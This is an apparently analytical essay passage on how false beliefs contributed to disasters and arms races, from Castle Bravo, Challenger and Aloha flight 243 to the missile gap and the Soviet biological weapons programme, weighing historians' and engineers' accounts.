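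Castle Bravo's designers predicted a yield of about 6 megatons, with a range of 4 to 8 according to the Nuclear Weapon Archive, but the bomb yielded 15. The historian Alex Wellerstein doubts the claim, made in some accounts, that they ignored lithium-7 altogether. In comments below his essay *Castle Bravo revisited* (2013), he explains that they were unsure how well lithium-7 would burn and had planned to test it. The exact reason for the miscalculation remains classified, according to the National Security Archive's *60th Anniversary of Castle BRAVO Nuclear Test* (2014), so it is hard to judge whether their estimate was reasonable.

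Fallout reached inhabited islands within hours. In *Castle Bravo*, an official history, Kunkle and Ristvet (2013) estimate that about 665 islanders received excessive doses. The fallout also contaminated the 23 crew members of a Japanese fishing boat, one of whom died that September of a liver illness that radiation may have aggravated. Using National Cancer Institute estimates, the National Security Archive reports that American nuclear tests might account for 55 percent of all cancers among the 82 people exposed on Rongelap and Ailinginae atolls.

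The Castle Bravo designers' premise was false, but it is much less clear that it caused the harm. The United States wanted a hydrogen bomb that an aircraft could carry, and would probably have tested this one even if it had expected 15 megatons. After the explosion showed the true yield, the country carried out five more tests by the middle of May. The military did learn from the explosion, and enlarged the danger zone around the test site from 57,000 to 570,000 square miles. The original zone was meant to keep foreign observers away rather than to protect anyone's health, and the fishing boat hit by fallout had been outside it.

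Even if the prediction of 6 megatons had been right, the bomb could still have contaminated inhabited islands. Wellerstein considers the radiological disaster "utterly avoidable" despite the uncertainty about the yield and the weather. The bomb exploded at ground level on a coral reef, which broke into particles heavy enough to fall back quickly. Two thirds of its energy came from fission, the splitting of heavy atoms, which produces most of the dangerous fallout. A 6-megaton explosion with the same share of fission would have made two fifths as much radioactive material as the real one. This is only a rough estimate, because the share might have been different.

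Another false belief probably mattered more. Mike, a hydrogen bomb that the United States exploded on a similar reef in 1952, produced a lot of fallout, but many planners thought it had produced very little. The wind had carried the fallout over open sea, while monitoring seems to have been confined to islands. Planners who understood this could have moved people off the nearest atolls before Bravo and still carried out the test. Instead, Rongelap's inhabitants waited two days for evacuation, by which time everyone in charge knew how large the explosion had been.

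### Three accounts of *Challenger*

The decision-makers' beliefs are more disputed in the case of *Challenger*. The space shuttle broke apart 73 seconds after its launch on 28 January 1986, killing its crew of seven. Rubber rings called O-rings had failed to seal a joint in one of its two solid-fuel booster rockets, and hot gas escaped through it. Gas had eroded O-rings on earlier flights, and cold weather stiffened the rubber. The night before the launch, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, argued against flying in the cold. NASA officials objected, and Thiokol's managers overruled their engineers.

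The presidential commission under William Rogers concluded that the senior officials who approved the Challenger launch did not know about the recent trouble with the O-rings, or that engineers at Thiokol still opposed flying. The commission thought it highly unlikely that these officials would have launched if they had known all the facts. On this account, people inside the organisation already knew the truth, and passing it upward would have saved the crew. But NASA's booster managers knew that gas had eroded the rings, and they still favoured launching after hearing the engineers' case.

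The physicist Richard Feynman, a member of the commission that investigated the Challenger accident, wrote an appendix to its report titled *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*. He found that working engineers put the chance of losing a shuttle at roughly 1 in 100 per flight, while managers put it at 1 in 100,000. If the managers were right, NASA could have launched a shuttle every day for 300 years and expected to lose only one. Of nearly 2,900 earlier rocket flights, 121 had failed, or about 1 in 25. Feynman thought 1 in 50 was fairer for mature designs, and that special care might bring the figure a little below 1 in 100. NASA eventually lost two shuttles in 135 missions, which is close to the engineers' estimate.

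The engineers did not always agree. When Feynman asked about the shuttle's main engines, NASA's engineers estimated a 1 in 300 chance of failure, but engineers at Rocketdyne, the manufacturer, estimated 1 in 10,000. Management again claimed 1 in 100,000. As a ratio, Rocketdyne's estimate was closer to management's than to that of NASA's engineers.

Feynman suggested two explanations for the managers' figure. They may have exaggerated the shuttle's safety to secure funds, in which case Congress or the passengers, not the managers, held any false belief it produced. Or they may have believed the figure because they communicated so badly with their engineers. Feynman did not choose between the two, although he wrote elsewhere in the appendix that officials "fooled themselves" about the O-rings.

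Feynman gives a persuasive example of how they did so. On one earlier flight, gas had eroded a ring a third of the way through its radius. In a test, a ring had failed only when someone cut it to a depth of one radius, so officials claimed a safety factor of three. But the designers had intended no erosion. Feynman compared the ring to a new bridge whose beam cracks a third of the way through under a normal load. The bridge is still standing, but its design has failed, and without knowing why the beam cracked, nobody can be sure the next crack will stop at the same depth.

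NASA's later conduct partly tests whether correcting the false belief changed its actions. It stopped flying for more than two and a half years, redesigned the joint, and then flew shuttles until 2011, even though Feynman's estimate of the risk of failure, about 1 in 100, was public. The managers' figure of 1 in 100,000 therefore probably hadn't kept the programme going, although persistence after a correction is weak evidence, and the new joint had removed one known danger. Feynman thought the worst effect of the exaggerated figure was that it encouraged ordinary citizens to fly. NASA did later cancel the programme that had put a schoolteacher, Christa McAuliffe, on board *Challenger*, but her death alone would have been enough reason to do so.

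The sociologist Diane Vaughan gave a third account in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), describing a process she called the normalisation of deviance. When gas first damaged the rings, engineers and managers recognised that the damage departed from the design. They analysed it, judged the risk acceptable and flew again. Each safe return made the next damage easier to accept, until they regarded such damage as an ordinary feature of the booster. Ansell's *Disaster Incubation*, an introduction to this literature, also describes what Vaughan called structural secrecy, in which dividing information among departments keeps people from seeing the whole problem.

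According to Vaughan, nobody at NASA knowingly gambled with the astronauts' lives. People followed the agency's procedures, which led them to a false belief. This makes the commission's remedy look less promising, because senior officials who received every document might have received the reassuring interpretation too. Vaughan attributed the way NASA distributed and interpreted information partly to competition, the agency's structure and the way it was regulated.

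The pressure to launch could have produced both the officials' belief that the erosion was acceptable and their decision to launch, just as the cost of repairs could have produced both the belief and the decision of Clifford's shipowner. Feynman observed that engineers could not meet the schedule under the original safety rules, so officials relaxed the rules, often with arguments that seemed logical. An official who was sincerely persuaded by these arguments might write the same memo calling the erosion acceptable as one who would have launched anyway.

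The incentives of NASA's managers support Vaughan's account. They had a great deal to lose from a televised disaster with a schoolteacher on board, and little to gain from launching that morning instead of waiting for warmer weather. In the threshold model from the previous section, their share of the loss was large enough that an accurate estimate of the risk would have stopped them. A deliberate gamble would therefore have made little sense, although this doesn't prove that the managers were sincere, because people under pressure sometimes take risks that are bad for themselves as well as others.

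### Epistemic accidents

Turner and Vaughan both describe warnings that people had and misread. In *Anatomy of a Disaster*, the sociologist John Downer (2010) argues that some accidents come without any warning that anyone could have recognised. He calls these epistemic accidents, and they happen because an engineering assumption turns out to be wrong even though there were sound reasons to hold it. His example is Aloha Airlines flight 243, a Boeing 737 that lost an eighteen-foot section of its roof at 24,000 feet over Hawaii on 28 April 1988. The pilots landed it, but a flight attendant fell to her death and 65 people were injured.

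Engineers knew that repeated flights would crack the aluminium skin, but they thought cracks grew slowly enough for inspectors to find them in time. In case inspectors missed one, Boeing had divided the skin into ten-inch panels bordered by straps, which were supposed to redirect a tear so that a single panel flapped open and released the cabin pressure safely. The design allowed for a crack of up to 40 inches. Boeing thought the worst damage would come from a broken engine blade, so it drove two 15-inch blades through a pressurised section, and the skin flapped open as planned. It also pressurised and depressurised half a fuselage 150,000 times, twice the number of cycles the aircraft was designed for, without producing a major crack.

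Boeing's tests left out conditions that contributed to the accident. Boeing had tested a new fuselage in a dry laboratory and later an old one that had not flown in Hawaii, and both were properly glued. Aloha's aircraft was nineteen years old and flew in warm, salty air, and the glue between its metal sheets had not bonded properly. Salt water got between the sheets and corroded them, which put extra stress on the rivets. Tiny cracks formed around many rivets in a row and then joined suddenly into a single tear that ran past the straps.

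Downer argues that better testing could not have fully solved this problem. To reproduce every condition, Boeing would have needed hundreds of aircraft with different manufacturing faults, and decades to let them age. Engineers therefore have to decide which differences between the test and the world they can ignore, and they make that decision using the same theories they are trying to test. However diligent they are, some of their well-supported beliefs will be wrong. Downer's later book *Rational Accidents* extends the argument to nuclear reactors and other technologies whose failure could be catastrophic.

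Flight 243 may not be a pure case of an accident caused by a false belief. Investigators at the National Transportation Safety Board blamed the airline's maintenance programme, and engineers already knew that poor bonding on early 737s could cause cracks. The airline replied that it had followed the rules and that its maintenance was not unusual. Downer points out that American investigators conventionally assign blame in accident reports, and that few, if any, penalties followed. Poor maintenance and a false belief could both have contributed. Better inspections might have saved this aircraft, but engineers everywhere would still have believed that small cracks could not quickly join into a huge one.

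Some structural failures in aircraft don't raise this difficulty. Downer's *What Boeing's Door-Plug Debacle Says About the Future of Aviation Safety* treats the January 2024 blowout of a panel on an Alaska Airlines 737 as a simple, preventable manufacturing or maintenance error.

The engineers in Downer's account are like the shipowner who hires a competent surveyor and still loses his ship to a hidden flaw. Blaming them would be unfair, but their false belief still seems to have caused harm. They wanted to prevent the roof from coming off, and had their belief been accurate, they would have changed the inspections before the accident, not after it. As of 2010, Downer knew of no similar accident since.

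He describes an even clearer case from 1954, that of the de Havilland Comet, an early jet airliner. One broke up over the sea, and investigators could not work out why. The false belief that the design was safe persisted, and four months later another Comet broke up for the same reason. Investigators then recovered enough wreckage to find that stress was cracking the metal at the corners of the square windows. Manufacturers removed the fault, and airliners have had rounded windows ever since. This supports the weak claim that some harms would not have happened if people had known better. It also shows that serious harm can occur before people gain the knowledge to prevent it, since engineers learned of the fault from the crashes.

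Downer expects such accidents to be most common where technology is newest. Aircraft manufacturers were slow to replace aluminium with composite materials partly because they had decades of experience with how aluminium fails. Their caution made aircraft safer without anyone having to know which assumption about composites would prove false.

### Perrow's normal accidents

The Yale sociologist Charles Perrow argued in *Normal Accidents* (1984) that some systems will have disasters however well people run them. He classified systems by two properties. In a complex system, many parts interact in ways that operators cannot easily see or predict. In a tightly coupled system, each event sets off the next quickly and automatically, leaving little time to intervene. A university is complex but loosely coupled, because the collapse of one department would not immediately harm the others. An assembly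 line is tightly coupled but simple. A nuclear power plant is dangerous because it is both complex and tightly coupled.

Perrow's main example is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. In Downer's summary, moisture from a blocked filter tripped valves and stopped cold water from flowing into the cooling system. Backup valves happened to be closed, and a tag hanging from a switch hid the warning light from the operators. A relief valve then jammed, while another light wrongly indicated that it had worked. Part of the reactor's core melted. Each fault was unremarkable by itself, but a plant has so many parts that some rare combination of faults will eventually occur.

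The operators had false beliefs about the state of the reactor, but Perrow argues that they could not realistically have had accurate ones. They knew that valves jam and indicator lights fail. They could not tell which valves and lights had failed that morning because of the failures themselves, and no reasonable amount of training or study would have given them that information in time.

Perrow and Downer therefore draw different lessons. If Aloha's roof had held that day, another old 737 would probably have failed in a similar way, so engineers could prevent a repetition by finding the faulty assumption. But the exact combination of failures at Three Mile Island might not recur in ten thousand years, and the accident did not disprove any theory about valves. Correcting the operators' beliefs about that combination would do little to prevent the next accident, which would involve a different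 one.

Perrow thought the surest protection was not to build certain systems at all. Beliefs can affect that decision, since people who underestimate the danger may approve a plant they would otherwise reject. The decision can also depend on who bears the danger. Perrow described part of his subject as "elites deciding what kind of risks the rest of us should run." Elites who are safe from the consequences might build the plant even if they accepted everything in his book.

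Perrow's theory of normal accidents covers fewer disasters than its name suggests. He used "normal" to mean inevitable, not common. He thought that most accidents in risky systems came from major failures that somebody could have prevented, and he did not count *Challenger* or the nuclear accident at Chernobyl as normal accidents. In the second edition of *Man-Made Disasters*, Turner and Pidgeon complained that complexity and coupling were hard to apply as separate measures and that Perrow's account was too deterministic. Commercial aircraft also fit the theory awkwardly, because Perrow classed large aircraft as complex and tightly coupled, yet they rarely crash. He claimed only that some accidents would happen, so a low accident rate does not refute him, but this also makes his theory difficult to test.

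### Failures that nobody investigated

Perrow complained that accident inquiries examine only the systems that failed, "not the ones with the same characteristics that have not failed." The shipowners' wreck files have the same flaw. The cases in this section include some examples of what inquiries leave out. The 1952 Mike test contaminated the open sea instead of a village because of the wind. Every shuttle that had returned with eroded O-rings flew under much the same assumptions as *Challenger*. Many airlines relied on Boeing's beliefs about cracks, but the roof came off an aircraft that made frequent short flights through salt air.

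In that last case, comparison would be difficult even with perfect records. If nearly every expert holds the same false belief, there are no better-informed airlines to compare with Aloha. Investigators can only compare outcomes before and after the belief was corrected, and they have to allow for anything else the accident changed, such as the number of inspections.

Another group of researchers, centred on the University of California at Berkeley, studied organisations that performed reliably in dangerous conditions, including aircraft carriers and air traffic control. This corrected the habit of looking only at disasters, but it still selected cases by their outcome. An organisation may avoid accidents because its beliefs are accurate, because it is lucky, or because it takes precautions that work even when its beliefs are wrong.

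Feynman came closer to a proper comparison by examining parts of the shuttle that had not failed. The three main engines worked perfectly on *Challenger*'s last flight, but he found that officials had relaxed the engines' safety rules in much the same way as the boosters'. They had originally required two sample engines to run without failure for twice as long as the engine they were approving. By 1986 they allowed some turbine blades to run for the equivalent of 1,375 seconds at full power, even though inspectors had already found a crack at that point. About two thirds of the blade sets tested for longer had cracks.

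By contrast, Feynman saw no sign that standards had slipped in the shuttle's software. A separate group tested it as a sceptical customer would and treated any error as serious. He had therefore found self-deception at NASA about the boosters, which caused a disaster, and about the engines, which had not, but none about the software. Three components are too few to estimate how often self-deception leads to disaster, and NASA improved the engines after 1986, so their later record doesn't show that the self-deception was harmless. But someone who had read only about the boosters would not have known that the engines had the same problem.

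The engineers who opposed the *Challenger* launch also lacked comparisons. To show that cold damaged the O-rings, they mainly discussed the flights on which damage had occurred. Some of those flights had been warm, so the pattern looked weak. The Rogers Commission later included the undamaged flights and found that the rings had been damaged on only 3 of the 20 flights at 66 degrees Fahrenheit or warmer, but on all 4 of the colder ones.

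## Arms races begun on mistaken intelligence

Unlike most of the people behind those accidents, who underestimated the danger they were in, governments can overestimate a threat by believing that a rival is about to acquire a decisive weapon when it has barely begun. In 2022 Haydn Belfield, then a researcher on catastrophic risk at the University of Cambridge, argued that the United States had made this mistake twice, when it built the atomic bomb and when it built up its long-range missiles after 1957. He wrote partly to warn people who might come to see themselves in an AI race with China. *Why policy makers should beware claims of new ‘arms races’*, published in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists that July, is a shorter version of the argument.

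On both occasions, Belfield says, brilliant and well-meaning experts became convinced that they were racing a totalitarian state. They urged their government to sprint, and many joined the work. He measures a sprint against the Manhattan Project, the wartime atomic bomb programme, which took 0.4 percent of American GDP in its peak year. But Germany decided in 1942 not to sprint for a bomb, and the Soviet Union chose not to mass-produce its first intercontinental missile. Belfield argues that American haste mainly brought dangerous weapons into the world sooner. He thinks it may have brought the bomb forward by a decade and large missile forces by about five years.

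If he is right, a false belief about an arms race caused harm in these cases. But that holds only if the belief was false when people acted on it, the government rushed its programme because of it, and a slower programme would have been safer.

### The German bomb

German chemists discovered at the end of 1938 that uranium atoms can split. In August 1939 Albert Einstein signed a letter to President Roosevelt, prepared with the refugee physicist Leo Szilard, warning that the discovery might lead to extremely powerful bombs. The letter asked for a link between the government and the physicists, more money for experiments, and a supply of uranium, which was much less than the Manhattan Project that Belfield says it called for. Roosevelt appointed a committee, whose first grant was $6,000. He approved a serious programme only in October 1941, after a British committee had reported that a bomb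 was feasible and might be ready in time to affect the war.

The fear of Germany had some basis. The German army put physicists, including Werner Heisenberg, to work on fission in September 1939, and from 1940 Germany controlled a Norwegian plant that made heavy water, which is useful in reactors. But the Allies were wrong about what happened next. Early in 1942 army officials concluded that the research would not produce a weapon soon enough to decide the war, and gave up control of it. In June the physicists told Albert Speer, the armaments minister, that a bomb would take three or four years, and Speer needed the raw materials and workers elsewhere. Small groups kept working, mainly on a reactor that never ran.

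Belfield says that Hitler decided against a sprint that June, which makes the episode sound more formal than it was. Speer wrote in his memoirs that the records of his conferences with Hitler covered 2,200 points, only one of which concerned nuclear fission. Germany seems to have drifted out of the race without much debate.

The Allies' belief was false, but it was warranted at the time. When Roosevelt committed himself in October 1941, the Germans had not yet turned the bomb down. Even a perfect spy in Berlin could have told him only that the army was paying for research and had not decided what to do with it. Even a modest probability that Hitler would have the only atomic bombs was a strong reason to build one first. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists article concedes that the American scientists were "surely right" to lead the sprint in 1942, given what they knew.

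Better intelligence could have changed the decision a little later. The army set up the Manhattan Project in August 1942, and the project spent most of its money after that, so an accurate report from Berlin that summer would have arrived in time, if anyone had been willing to act on it. Einstein said he would have done nothing had he known that the Germans would fail. But he said this after Hiroshima and had never worked on the project, and the people who did work on it had a chance to act on the same knowledge.

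In November 1944 an American intelligence mission called Alsos, which followed the Allied armies across Europe, found the papers of a leading German physicist in Strasbourg. They showed that Germany was nowhere near having an atomic bomb. Samuel Goudsmit, the mission's chief scientist, later recalled telling an officer that the United States would not need to use its own. The officer replied that if the country had such a weapon, it would use it.

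That autumn, a British colleague told Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist who had come to Los Alamos with the British team, that Germany had no programme left to deter. Rotblat resigned, the only scientist to leave the project for that reason. Daniel Ellsberg, a former nuclear planner, writes in his memoir *The Doomsday Machine* (2017), one of Belfield's main sources, that officials threatened to deport Rotblat if he told his colleagues why he was leaving.

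The correction test therefore shows clearly that Rotblat's conduct depended on the fear of a German bomb. The result is different for his colleagues, who could have learned much the same facts. In *Leaving the Bomb Project* (1985), Rotblat described the reasons they gave for staying. The most common was curiosity about whether the bomb would work. Others thought it would save American lives in the war against Japan, and some agreed with Rotblat but feared for their careers. Most of these colleagues had given a different reason for joining the project.

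By then the uranium and plutonium factories were nearly complete, so the project's survival is weak evidence of why it began. Someone who would never have started it in 1942 on accurate information could reasonably have wanted to finish it in 1944, with Japan still fighting. Some of those in charge may never have shared the scientists' reason. General Leslie Groves, who ran the project from September 1942, testified in 1954 that within about two weeks of taking charge he had regarded the Soviet Union as the enemy and had proceeded on that basis. He said this at the height of the Cold War, when it was convenient to remember it that way. If it is true, news in 1943 that Germany was not close to a bomb would have led some physicists to leave, but Groves would still have had his reason to continue.

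The last step, from the sprint to the harm, is the most speculative. The bombs killed well over 100,000 people in Hiroshima and Nagasaki, and historians still disagree about how the war would have ended without them. Belfield's suggestion of a decade's delay assumes that no government would have paid for a sprint in peacetime. He adds that the Soviets caught up in four years only because they stole American secrets. The historian David Holloway, in *Stalin and the Bomb* (1994), estimates that without espionage they would have needed two or three years more. But his estimate assumes that the Americans still built the bomb, so the Soviets would have known that such a weapon worked. Belfield imagines that nobody built one before Stalin died in March 1953, and that international control might then have had a better chance. That is possible, but both sides might instead have built the first bombs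 in secret during the Cold War, without having seen what they do to a city.

### From the bomber gap to the missile gap

American fears about Soviet missiles grew out of an earlier mistake about bombers. At a Moscow air display in July 1955, American attachés counted 28 of a new long-range bomber, the Bison. Air Force analysts assumed the Soviets had built about twice as many, and used the factory's floor space to estimate how fast it could build more. By 1956 the official estimate was 500 Bisons within four or five years. In the JFK Library's *50th Anniversary of the Missile Gap Controversy*, the transcript of a panel of historians, Timothy Naftali says the Soviets flew the same aircraft in a loop. The journalist Fred Kaplan writes that nobody has confirmed this.

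*Penetrating the Iron Curtain*, by Bird and Bird, reprints a chapter by Kaplan alongside a declassified CIA history. According to Kaplan, the figure of 500 bombers came largely from analysts' belief that the Soviets wanted to be able to destroy American bases and cities, which American studies had calculated would take about that many. CIA economists then looked at photographs of the planes' tail numbers and found some ending in 10 to 14 and in 20 to 24, but none in 15 to 19. The factory was evidently building Bisons in batches of five, not ten, so the Soviets had about half as many as the Air Force thought.

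In August 1957 the Soviet Union announced that it had tested an intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM), and in October it launched Sputnik, the first satellite. The economists had won their argument about bombers, but the assumption behind the bomber estimate survived. Kaplan writes that Air Force intelligence simply replaced "bombers" with "ICBMs" and kept the figure of 500.

The new forecasts were worse than the old ones. Greg Thielmann, a former State Department officer, reports in the Arms Control Association's *The Missile Gap Myth and Its Progeny* that in late 1957 the Air Force predicted the Soviets would have 500 missiles in 1960, while the CIA predicted 100. Kaplan quotes the joint official estimate from that November, which predicted the Soviets would reach 500 by the end of 1962, or by the end of 1961 with a crash programme. The table compares the forecasts with the CIA's later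 reconstruction of the number of launchers.

| Forecast | Date it applied to | Soviet ICBMs or launchers forecast | Actual launchers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Air Force, late 1957 | 1960 | 500 | 4 (mid-year) |
| CIA, late 1957 | 1960 | 100 | 4 (mid-year) |
| Joint estimate, February 1960 | Mid-1961 | 140–200 | 4 |
| Joint estimate, February 1960 | Mid-1963 | 350–450 | 91 |
| Air Force dissent, February 1960 | Mid-1963 | 640 | 91 |
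| Joint estimate, June 1961 | Mid-1961 | 50–100 | 4 |
| Air Force dissent, June 1961 | Mid-1961 | At least 120 | 4 |

Thielmann counts only two deployed Soviet missiles at the end of 1960, and the difference may come from counting missiles instead of launchers. The United States had its first operational ICBM in September 1959, a few months before the Soviet Union, and never had fewer ICBMs than the Soviets during the supposed missile gap.

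Until January 1960, according to the Arms Control Association, analysts estimated how many missiles the Soviets could build, not how many they were likely to build. Some of the early figures were therefore not quite false beliefs, since a factory may well have had the capacity to make 500 missiles even if nobody ordered them. The error arose when politicians compared this theoretical maximum with the much firmer number in American plans and called the difference a gap.

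The analysts also had some excuse for their mistake about Soviet plans. The first Soviet ICBM was huge and awkward, and its fuel could not be stored in it for long. Soviet leaders decided to deploy only a handful and wait for better designs, but they kept testing it, and American analysts took the tests as the best evidence that deployment would follow. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, encouraged this belief in February 1959 with a knowingly false announcement that his country had organised mass production of ICBMs. According to the CIA history, two of the agency's own analysts accepted this as fact in a paper that June. John Prados, another member of the JFK Library panel, adds that the Soviets had recruited an American colonel with access to the secret estimates, so Khrushchev could find out what the Americans believed.

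There was also evidence against a Soviet crash programme, mainly that the Soviets had run fewer missile tests than expected. By August 1958 they had tested only six ICBMs, but an American manufacturer estimated that a missile needed at least twenty tests. An expert panel advising the CIA expected 30 or 40 tests by the middle of 1959. When it met that August, the Soviets had made only 25, and the panel concluded that there was no crash programme. Even so, it was hard to prove that such a large country had no hidden missiles.

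### Four missiles or twenty-five

Satellite photographs and a Soviet informant, Colonel Oleg Penkovsky, settled the matter in 1961, but accounts of that year differ on the number of Soviet missiles. Ellsberg remembered a new estimate that the Soviets had "exactly four ICBMs", all at Plesetsk in northern Russia. Belfield dates this estimate to 7 June 1961, but the estimate of that date gave a range of 50 to 100 launchers, and the Army and Navy dissented, putting the number at "a few".

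The major correction came on 21 September. *National Intelligence Estimate, NIE 11–8/1–61* (1961), published by the US State Department, announces a "sharp downward revision" in estimated Soviet strength, and the CIA history gives the new range as 10 to 25 launchers. Another State Department printing, *National Intelligence Estimate*, describes the Soviet ICBM force as only a limited threat to nuclear forces based in the United States.

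The Soviets therefore had four launchers, but Prados says that number never appeared in a US national intelligence estimate. The CIA history notes that analysts did not firmly identify Plesetsk as a site for these missiles until 1962. Ellsberg may have heard an informal figure, or he may have misremembered the estimate as the number that everyone learned later. His main point holds either way, because even 25 missiles were too few for the surprise attack that he and his colleagues had feared.

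### Who believed in it?

The historian Christopher Preble titled a 2003 article *Who Ever Believed in the "Missile Gap"?* In his book on the subject, he argues that the Kennedy administration perpetuated the myth to justify a military build-up. If nobody in power believed in the gap, the claim was insincere, and better intelligence could not have prevented the build-up.

President Eisenhower did not believe in the missile gap. He had asked an aide what had become of the earlier bomber gap, and the answer made him suspicious of claims of a new gap. He also had photographs from U-2 spy planes, but he kept them secret even from Congress, so he could not explain to his critics why he was calm.

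The analysts at RAND, the California research institute where Ellsberg worked on nuclear strategy for the Air Force, almost certainly believed in the missile gap. Ellsberg recalls that he and another young analyst, Alain Enthoven, did not join RAND's very generous pension plan because they didn't expect to live long enough to collect. But their information was poor. After 1958 the CIA stopped sending the national estimates to contractors, and RAND received only the Air Force's numbers. As a precaution, its analysts tested their conclusions against smaller Soviet forces of 150 or 250 missiles, but they had no way of knowing that the Army and Navy expected only 50 by mid-1961.

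The Air Force is a harder case. Its leaders accepted RAND's warning that Soviet missiles might destroy their bombers on the ground, and used it to argue for buying more bombers to allow for losses and for keeping some in the air at all times. Pilots enjoyed the flying, and it would wear the planes out sooner. The leaders rejected RAND's proposal to put the bombers in hardened underground shelters, saying that shelters would cost too much and might not work. Kaplan thinks the real reason was that shelters would have weakened the case for the other measures. The generals may have been sincere, but they acted on the warning mainly in ways that enlarged the Air Force, much as Mercier and Altay would expect if people act first and use beliefs to justify what they do.

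Kennedy campaigned on the missile gap in 1960. Day's *Of myths and missiles* shows that Kennedy had seen the secret intelligence, although people often say in his defence that he had not. Allen Dulles, the head of the CIA, briefed him on Soviet missiles on 23 July. When Kennedy asked how the United States compared, Dulles told him to ask the Defense Department. In October Kennedy was still telling a television audience that the Soviets would be ahead in the early 1960s.

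This makes Kennedy less ignorant, but not necessarily a liar. A week after the briefing, the intelligence agencies finished a new estimate, in which the CIA's preferred figure was 400 Soviet ICBMs by the middle of 1963. Even a candidate who believed that estimate would have been wrong by a factor of four. Day thinks Kennedy could legitimately side with the Air Force until late 1961, when satellites had photographed enough of Siberia to rule out a large hidden force. As president, Kennedy secretly recorded a conversation with his defence secretary, Robert McNamara, in which he joked that he was one of those who had spread the myth, "a patriotic and misguided man". He then asked for a study of how the myth had come about. It therefore seems more likely that he had been mistaken than that he had known all along, although Naftali suspects he also wanted the study to help him in a fight over the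 military budget.

### A thousand Minutemen

That fight is the best test of whether the fear drove the build-up. McNamara told reporters in February 1961, a few weeks after taking office, that he saw no missile gap. Kaplan says that people in power generally understood this by about March, months before the intelligence estimates reflected it. The United States still went on to build 1,000 Minutemen, solid-fuel missiles kept ready for launch in underground silos.

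Kaplan told the JFK Library audience that the White House wanted 600 missiles, the Joint Chiefs of Staff wanted 2,000, and the Strategic Air Command, which would operate them, wanted 10,000. When Kennedy asked McNamara why he had chosen 1,000, McNamara replied, "That's all I can get the Chiefs down to." He was already cancelling more than a dozen of the generals' other projects and thought he could push them no further. The military more or less got its way, because 550 of the missiles later carried three warheads each, which brought the total number of warheads above 2,000.

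The fear of a Soviet lead therefore cannot explain why the programme continued on that scale, though it better explains why the programme began. After Sputnik the government started or accelerated about a dozen strategic weapons programmes, and many people in Congress and the Air Force sincerely thought that the country was in danger. By 1961 those programmes had the support of contractors, crews and congressmen, who continued to back them after satellite pictures showed that the Soviet Union was not ahead.

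Besides institutional interest, the prospect of a future Soviet build-up was a reason to continue. Naftali reports that Kennedy was told the Soviets might begin a large programme at any time, which would leave a country that had cut back behind four years later. This concern was fairly accurate. Penkovsky, who exposed Khrushchev's bluff, also warned that the Soviet Union would eventually have many missiles, and by 1970 it had more than a thousand. The White House's figure of 600 may roughly indicate what well-informed people would have built without pressure from the generals, though it was still far more than the Soviets' four. Correcting the mistaken intelligence may have had some effect, since Prados says the end of the missile gap led to a cut in the planned Minuteman force.

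Belfield's claim that the mistake brought ICBMs into the world much sooner is also doubtful. Eisenhower had made the first American ICBM a top national priority in 1955, two years before anyone spoke of a missile gap, and it was ready less than two years after the alarming estimate of November 1957. The scare could have affected how many missiles the country bought and how soon, but it is unlikely to have affected whether the country had them. The scare also had some good effects. RAND worried mainly that American forces were vulnerable to a surprise attack, and the United States responded in part by putting missiles in silos and submarines, where a first strike could not easily destroy them. This reduces the temptation for either side to strike first.

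The most dangerous consequence may have come from the way the government revealed that it knew the United States was ahead. Roswell Gilpatric, a senior Pentagon official, announced it in a speech on 21 October 1961. Robert Kennedy, the president's brother, had a private channel to Moscow, but apparently nobody thought of using it to tell Khrushchev quietly. Khrushchev had announced the test of the largest bomb in history four days before the speech, which weakens Belfield's suggestion that the Soviets exploded it in reply. Naftali, who has studied the records of the Soviet leadership, makes a stronger case that the speech helped lead to the Cuban missile crisis a year later. Khrushchev's whole strategy had depended on the bluff, and when it failed he looked for other ways to frighten the Americans. President Kennedy afterwards put the chance that the crisis would end in war at between one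 in three and even.

### The Soviet biological weapons programme

In another of Belfield's examples, the Soviets were mistaken about the Americans. President Nixon renounced biological weapons on 25 November 1969, and the United States destroyed its stocks. In 1972 both countries signed the Biological Weapons Convention, which bans developing, producing or stockpiling such weapons but provides for no inspections. The Soviet Union then secretly expanded its programme into the largest in history. Much of the work took place inside Biopreparat, an organisation founded in the early 1970s that pretended to develop civilian drugs and vaccines. Belfield argues that the Soviets expanded the programme at least partly because they thought the United States was ahead in genetics and would cheat.

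The best-known witness to this belief is Ken Alibek, who became Biopreparat's deputy director and moved to the United States in 1992. His memoir *Biohazard* (1999) describes colleagues who assumed that Nixon's renunciation was a trick. Alibek joined only in 1975, so he has no first-hand knowledge of what the leaders thought when they approved the expansion. The belief was also comfortable for people whose job was to develop biological weapons.

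The American government may have helped to convince the Soviets that the United States was secretly continuing its biological weapons programme. Raymond Garthoff, a former American ambassador and historian of the Cold War, reported in 2000 that American counterintelligence had used double agents to spread this false claim. A similar operation had passed false research on nerve gas to Soviet intelligence, in the hope that Soviet chemists would waste years on it. If the Soviet leadership heard the claim about biological weapons and believed it, American officials gave their rival a false reason to break a treaty that their own president had championed. Nobody has shown that this happened, and the relevant Soviet military archives remain closed.

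The Soviet Union also had other motives. It had studied biological weapons since the 1920s, so disbelief in Nixon's promise can explain only why it enlarged the programme. Soviet biology was weak because Stalin had backed Trofim Lysenko, an agronomist who rejected genetics. Yuri Ovchinnikov, a leading biochemist, told the leadership that the new genetics could produce better weapons, partly because military money could rebuild the field. Belfield himself says that the programme's military and industrial backers lobbied for it and shaped how the leadership saw the need for it, so they may have created some of the fear that justified it.

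The Soviet leadership might not have stopped even if it had been perfectly informed. Under a treaty without inspections, a government that wants these weapons only as a deterrent has less need of them once it learns that the other side is complying. But a government that wants an advantage has more reason to cheat, because it now knows that it can have a monopoly.

In December 1991, Alibek visited former American weapons sites with a Soviet delegation. By his account, he saw that the American programme had ended long before, but officials at home still wanted a report that found evidence of one. He resigned soon afterwards, the closest Soviet parallel to Rotblat's departure from the Manhattan Project. President Yeltsin ordered an end to offensive work in 1992. By then a defector had exposed the Soviet programme, Britain and the United States were pressing Moscow about it, and the Soviet state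 had collapsed, so the decision cannot be attributed to better information about the Americans.

The programme killed at least 66 people in 1979, when anthrax spores escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk. But the plant dated from the 1940s, and the accident might have happened even if Soviet leaders had believed Nixon.

### Rivals that Washington underestimated

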